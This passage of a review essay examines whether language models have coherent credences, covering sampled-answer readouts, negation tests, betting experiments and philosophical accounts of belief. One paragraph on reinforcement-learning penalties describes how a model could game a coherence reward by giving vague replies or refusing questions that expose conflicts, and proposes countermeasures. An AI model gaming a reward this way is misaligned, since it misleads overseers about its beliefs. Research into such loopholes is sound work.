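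In Llama 3.1 8B, the average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. These averages were taken over many sequences, so their stability doesn't prove that the property holds within each one. For instance, if half the sequences run A, B, A, B and so on, and the other half run B, A, B, A, the average probability of A stays at 50%. But within a sequence, once the model has written an A, the probability of another A is 0 for the next answer and 1 for the one after that, so the property fails. Kim and colleagues therefore call a stable average necessary but not sufficient for the property.

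The settled answers were less accurate on a set of common-sense questions. Llama was right 78% of the time when asked directly, but only 50% of the time when the researchers used the shares of answers in the long sequences. Starting each sequence with five answers from separate conversations reduced the drift and restored accuracy to 78%. The researchers also trained the model to make its early probabilities match its later ones. This reduced the drift further, and accuracy was 77% to 78% when they again supplied the starting answers. Calibration improved in some comparisons and worsened in others.

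The method uses shares of sampled answers, but answer-class probabilities come from separate conversations and can't drift, because no reply influences the next. The study also didn't include logically linked questions. Researchers could add them by generating sequences for a statement and for its negation, then checking whether the shares of "yes" sum to 1 once they settle.

### Applying these methods to sampled answers

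Correcting answer-class probabilities would require no access to the model's internals, but the method should account for the number of replies. Hess and Levine's version of the nearest coherent set for independent trials does this. For a negation pair, it amounts to pooling the replies and counting "no" to the negation as "yes" to the statement. If 11 of 16 replies say "yes" to the statement and 8 of 16 say "no" to its negation, the pooled share is (11 + 8)/32 = 0.59. If the negation instead drew 12 refusals and only four usable replies, two of them "no", the pooled share is (11 + 2)/20 = 0.65. A plain average of the two estimates would still be 0.59, because it gives the four replies as much weight as the 16.

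Pooling doubles the sample when both questions have 16 usable replies, so it might improve accuracy just by reducing noise. A fair test would compare the pooled share with the share from 32 replies to the original question. If the pooled share were more accurate, the negated question would have added information that extra replies to the original did not.

Such corrections assume that both shares estimate the same credence. The quiz contestant named Canberra every time but always said "no" when asked whether Canberra was the capital, so the shares were 1 and 0. If both questions got the same number of replies, the corrected value is 0.5 whether the contestant's credence in Canberra is 0.26 or 0.49.

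Training is harder to transfer from token probabilities to sampled answers. When a model must answer "yes" or "no" in one word, the share of samples giving each answer at temperature 1 is approximately that answer's token probability, so a penalty on one also affects the other. For open questions and replies with written reasoning, a count of replies does not change smoothly with the model's weights, so researchers would need reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model according to a reward for each reply. For example, if the shares of "yes" to a statement and its negation summed to 1.2, every "yes" to either question would receive a lower reward.

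Sampling noise would also distort the penalty. If a coherent model says "yes" half the time to both questions, 16 replies to each produce an average squared gap of 0.031 by chance. If it always says "yes" to one and "no" to the other, the gap is zero. Penalizing the squared gap would therefore train the model to be certain. Multiplying the signed gaps from two separate batches of replies would remove this bias, much as Potash's persistent gap does with different wordings.

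The grouping step creates another loophole. A model could lower its penalty by giving vague replies, such as "a city in Australia", that the judge puts in a single class, or by refusing questions that expose a conflict. To prevent this, the reward would have to include correctness on questions with known answers, much as the calibration term did in the arbitrage experiments, and count refusals instead of discarding them.

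## Whether incoherence counts against a model having credences

Correcting a model's probabilities makes sense only if they are estimates of something. A sceptic could argue that the violations show there is nothing to estimate:

- If a model has credences, they are coherent.
- The readout reports the model's credences accurately.
- The readout's values break the rules of probability.
- Therefore the model has no credences.

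The conclusion follows from the premises, but the tests only check the premise that the values break the rules of probability. The premise that credences must be coherent is doubtful, because people have degrees of belief and break the rules too. The premise that the readout is accurate is just as doubtful, because two readouts of the same model can err in opposite directions.

### Incoherent beliefs or an inaccurate readout

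As Matta and colleagues point out, a violation shows that the model's beliefs are incoherent, that the readout doesn't reflect them faithfully, or both. It doesn't show which. Suppose the shares of "yes" answers for a statement and its negation are 0.7 and 0.6. The model may have credences of 0.7 and 0.6, or it may have coherent credences of 0.55 and 0.45 and a tendency to say "yes" that adds 0.15 to each share.

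Matta and colleagues separate these cases by requiring the readout to give the same value for two wordings of a question, and for two wordings of an answer, before they attribute a violation to the model's beliefs. Sampled shares automatically meet the requirement on answers, because every reply in a class is assigned the whole class's share. They failed the requirement on questions, but the reworded questions were about single facts, while the violations came from two-step questions. A better test would reword the linked questions and collect many more replies to each, to reduce sampling noise.

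A readout that stays stable across wordings may still not measure credences. A bias that adds 0.15 to every "yes" would be stable, and so would the answers of a quiz contestant who always gives the likeliest answer. An unstable readout is also ambiguous, because coherence requires equal probabilities for equivalent wordings, and the model's credences may not be coherent. If a model believed a claim more strongly in one wording than in another, an accurate readout would show the difference. Matta and colleagues rule this out by defining credences over classes of equivalent questions. That is reasonable for an ideal believer, but whether a real model resembles one is still in question.

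Researchers could learn more by measuring a suspected distortion directly. For example, they could estimate a model's lean towards "yes" on one set of questions, subtract it from the answers to another set and see whether the violations there disappear.

### A definition of credence for language models

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, distinguish being irrational from being arational. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational because they break norms of rationality that apply to them, while a toaster is arational because those norms don't apply to it. So we have to know whether a model has beliefs before we can call it irrational for breaking those norms.

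Hofweber and colleagues decide this by asking what a model's internal states are for. A false belief is defective because it is false, but someone who imagines being the head chef of a French restaurant makes no mistake, even if it isn't true. A base model's internal states serve to predict text. Even if they include a representation of the world, its purpose is to improve the predictions, so Hofweber and colleagues conclude that base models generally have no beliefs. Training that rewards truthful answers can give internal states the purpose of being true, as can input from a camera or training on texts chosen for their truth. Such models might well have beliefs. The argument assumes that the internal states represent the world. Hofweber and colleagues also acknowledge that human raters reward what they believe to be true, which may not be closely enough connected to what is true.

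Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models are better calibrated than models trained further as assistants. This is awkward for the view that base models have no beliefs, because their answer probabilities look more like good degrees of belief than those of assistant models.

Hofweber and colleagues then raise an objection to talk of credences in any language model. Next-token probabilities belong to tokens, not propositions, and they describe how a text is likely to continue, not how strongly anyone believes something. Their answer is to define credence in terms of these probabilities. Put the question "Is it the case that p?" to the model and add up the probabilities of all replies that assent, such as "yes", "sure" and "I couldn't agree more". Call the total as(p), and call the total for replies that dissent ds(p). The model's credence in p is

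cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))

This is the normalization used for P(True), extended to every way of assenting or dissenting. It gives the answer-class probability of "yes" that we would get from unlimited sampling at temperature 1, with refusals discarded. For questions in this form, sampling faithfulness is therefore true by definition, and we no longer have to separate bad beliefs from a bad readout. If the values for a statement and its negation sum to 1.3, so do the model's credences. Hofweber and colleagues accept this consequence. They deliberately leave complementarity out of the definition and say that violating it counts against the model's rationality, not against its having credences.

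The definition can give the wrong credence. The quiz contestant has a credence of 0.7 in a statement but says "yes" to it every time, so the formula returns 1. Hofweber and colleagues argue that a model more confident in a statement will be more likely to say "yes", other things being equal. That supports using the formula to rank statements by confidence, but the rules of probability apply to the values themselves. The definition also covers only beliefs that a model reveals in its answers, so it would fail for a model that lies.

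Contradictory answers are also hard to interpret if a model learned from contradictory text and was later rewarded for truthfulness. The model may have failed to be truthful or modelled the text well. Hofweber and colleagues suggest training models from scratch on text with a known amount of contradiction. In a companion study that did this, the model's probabilities appeared to follow the degree of incoherence in the text.

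### Doubts about all three readouts

Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, argue that researchers who speak of a model's confidence generally mean it literally. Researchers can't just mean token probabilities, because they attribute confidence in claims about the world and not only in claims about the next word. They also mean more than a number that predicts accuracy. They say they want honest models, and Lin and colleagues warned that a model could be calibrated by simply imitating a calibrated person. That warning makes sense only if the model's own confidence is more than such a number. If researchers mean "confidence" literally, their statements about a model's confidence can be false, and all of them are false if models have no credences.

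Keeling and Street consider it plausible that models have credences but find the evidence inconclusive. The most promising argument is that credences would explain some of what models can do, such as navigating a simulated space described in text. But statistical patterns in language might explain the same abilities. Probes can predict better than chance from a model's activations whether a statement is true, but Keeling and Street point out that this would also be possible if the activations encoded desires that happened to correlate with the truth. And even if the activations encode something like belief, that belief may not come in degrees.

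Keeling and Street also doubt that the existing readouts would detect credences if models had them. A stated probability is one random draw from the several numbers the model might have written. Sampled answers depend on the temperature and on settings that exclude unlikely tokens, which can make almost any model look certain. Keeling and Street suggest sampling at temperature 1 with no tokens excluded, since this reflects the probabilities the model learned in training. The MuSiQue tests used a temperature of 0.5. Keeling and Street say that even with the better settings, there is no account of why a degree of belief should reliably appear as a share of replies. Such an account is needed because a model could, like the quiz contestant, always give the same answer at temperature 1, however confident it was.

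For token probabilities, they reject the formula that Hofweber and colleagues defend. The formula leaves out irrelevant tokens such as "triangle", but it also leaves out "probably", "unlikely" and "unsure", which do express an attitude to the statement. It is unclear how to combine a 70% probability of "yes" with a 12% probability of "probably". Hofweber and colleagues exclude hedged replies on purpose. They want to check whether a model's hedges match its credences, and the check would be circular if the hedges helped to determine the credences. This is a good reason to keep hedges and credences apart, but it doesn't show that the probabilities left after removing the hedges are the model's credences.

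The disagreement also matters for sampled answers. Suppose 30% of replies say "yes", 20% say "no" and 50% say "probably". The probability of "yes" is 0.6 if the researcher discards the hedged replies and 0.8 if the judge groups "probably" with "yes".

These doubts would apply equally to a model whose numbers obeyed every rule of probability. A program that always gives each of three labels a probability of 1/3, and each complement 2/3, is coherent without reading the question. A person who had no idea which label was right might give the same numbers but, unlike the program, would change them after learning something relevant. So we can't infer that a model has credences from coherence alone.

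### The human standard

In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a conjunction more probable than one of its parts. In their best-known example, people read about Linda, an outspoken woman concerned with social justice. Many then judge it more likely that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than that she is a bank teller. We don't normally conclude from this that these people lack degrees of belief.

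Models sometimes break the rules of probability less often than people do. In the election survey that Imannezhad and colleagues used, GPT-5 made conjunction errors about a third as often as people. If such errors ruled out having credences, they would rule out people before GPT-5. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) reports a similar result for the percentages that 19 models attach to opposite words such as "likely" and "unlikely". If the two words divide the scale between them, their percentages should add up to 100, and the models came closer to this than people did. This result concerns the meanings of words, though, and not beliefs about events. A post on a statistics blog, *A decision theorist walks into a seminar* (Jessica, 2026), recounts a talk at which someone objected to using the word "beliefs" for language models. The speaker answered that it isn't clear people's beliefs are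 consistent either.

The comparison with humans shows that incoherence does not rule out credences, but it gives no positive reason to think that models have them. Our reason for thinking that people have credences comes largely from their behaviour. Someone who gets the Linda problem wrong still takes an umbrella when rain seems likely, and we can predict this from what they believe about the weather.

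Interpretationism, a position in philosophy, suggests an answer to how much coherence is enough. It holds that a system has particular beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions sufficiently well by assuming that it is rational and has them. On this view, a model doesn't need any particular score on a negation test to have credences. Violations of the rules of probability count against its having them only insofar as they make its behaviour hard to predict.

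### Bets and challenged answers

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models*, tested whether models act on the probabilities they give. They asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, about 366 future events from Metaculus, recording both token probabilities and stated probabilities. Then they offered each model a bet at the market's odds. For example, if a bettor with $100 thinks an event is 55.4% likely and the market's probability is 45.4%, the bet that maximizes the expected logarithm of the bettor's wealth is $18.30 on "yes".

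No model bet on the side favoured by its own probability more than 79% of the time, and the GPT models usually bet on the other side. Every model except Gemma 2 9B picked the right side when the event was a fair coin toss and the odds were skewed, so inability to bet was not the main reason for these mistakes. The direction of a model's bets when it was maximizing expected money also had a correlation of about 0.85 to 0.90 with their direction when it was maximizing the expected logarithm of money. Pal and colleagues conclude that the models' actions are consistent with each other but not with the models' beliefs.

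The token readout may also have missed the belief behind the bets. For that readout, a model had to answer with a single letter. The betting prompt instructed it to form its own estimate, showed it the market's probability and allowed it to reason, so it may have reached a different estimate. A model that adopted the market's probability would have had no reason to prefer either side, but the prompt required a bet. The betting prompt that the paper reproduces also contains a worked example in which the right bet is on "yes". A model that copied the example would bet on "yes" under both goals, whatever it believed. The coin-toss prompt had an example for each side.

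In a different experiment, Pal and colleagues tested whether models defend confident answers more often than unconfident ones. For each question, they measured confidence as the share of 100 replies sampled at temperature 1 that matched the model's answer at temperature 0. Then they challenged the temperature 0 answer, for instance by telling the model it was wrong, and recorded whether the model kept it. The experiment bears on the account by Hofweber and colleagues, who say that a stronger belief should be harder to give up.

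The researchers sorted the answers into ten groups by confidence and computed the rank correlation between a group's confidence and how often the model kept the answers in that group.

| Average over four question sets | Sampled share | Token probability |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.585 | 0.039 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.573 | 0.761 |
| Mistral Small | 0.684 | 0.421 |

The correlation for sampled shares was positive in all 12 combinations of model and question set, though close to zero in some. The correlation for token probabilities was negative in three. Pal and colleagues provide some evidence that sampled shares carry information about how a model will act. But part of the correlation may be automatic, because a model that ignored the challenge and sampled another answer would still repeat an answer with a share of 0.95 more often than one with a share of 0.40. A rank correlation, like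 the AUROC, also can't show that a share of 0.70 is a credence of 0.70.

### One number behind many decisions

Newer models behave much more predictably. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf is the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment gives the higher result. For each case they asked for three probability judgments and 13 decisions, such as whether to test the patient. They then inferred a single number z between 0 and 1 for each case and assumed that the chance of a given decision rises steadily with it:

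log-odds of the decision = α + β × log-odds of z, with β > 0

The values of α and β can differ between decisions but not between cases. If the model acts on a degree of belief, a value of z inferred from some of its answers should predict its other answers.

For the most capable models, predictions of one answer from the others ranked a pair of cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. For the best models, one stated probability provided over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. Weaker models were less predictable, and their decisions depended on how the researchers described the stakes. A model should make the same decision whether it is told to act when the probability exceeds one third, offered a bet at 2:1 odds, or told that a missed case is twice as bad as a false alarm, but weaker models often demanded a higher probability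 for the bet. Smolin and Wilder suggest that these models still have degrees of belief but don't necessarily hold them as probabilities. On this view, a model's numbers can break the rules of probability even though one underlying belief guides all its decisions about a case.

These results are the best evidence so far that some models have credences in the interpretationist sense. They don't show that the credences are coherent, because all 16 questions about a case concern the same event. A model could have a z of 0.7 for "the patient has the disease" and 0.6 for "the patient does not", and each value could perfectly predict its own set of decisions. The results also don't establish credences in Keeling and Street's sense, which are internal states that cause behaviour. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could grant all their findings and still deny that models have beliefs.

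One of their experiments raises a problem specific to sampled answers. They had two models reason about a case several times and asked for a probability repeatedly after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers to a case depended on which reasoning came before. Separate runs of a model can therefore reach different beliefs, and the share of replies that give a particular answer combines those beliefs. If 11 of 16 runs are certain of Canberra and five of Sydney, the share for Canberra is 0.69, but no run has a credence of 0.69.

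Averaging over runs does not by itself cause incoherence, because an average of coherent probabilities is coherent as long as the weights stay the same. But a question's wording can change the weights. Suppose that in 60% of runs the model becomes certain a statement is true when asked whether it is true, and in 60% it becomes certain the statement is false when asked whether it is false. The two shares of "yes" sum to 1.2, even though the model might answer both questions consistently within each run. Researchers could check for this by saving many pieces of reasoning and, after each one, asking about the statement and its negation separately. If the shares then summed to 1, the original violation would have come from a difference between runs and not from a contradiction within any of them.
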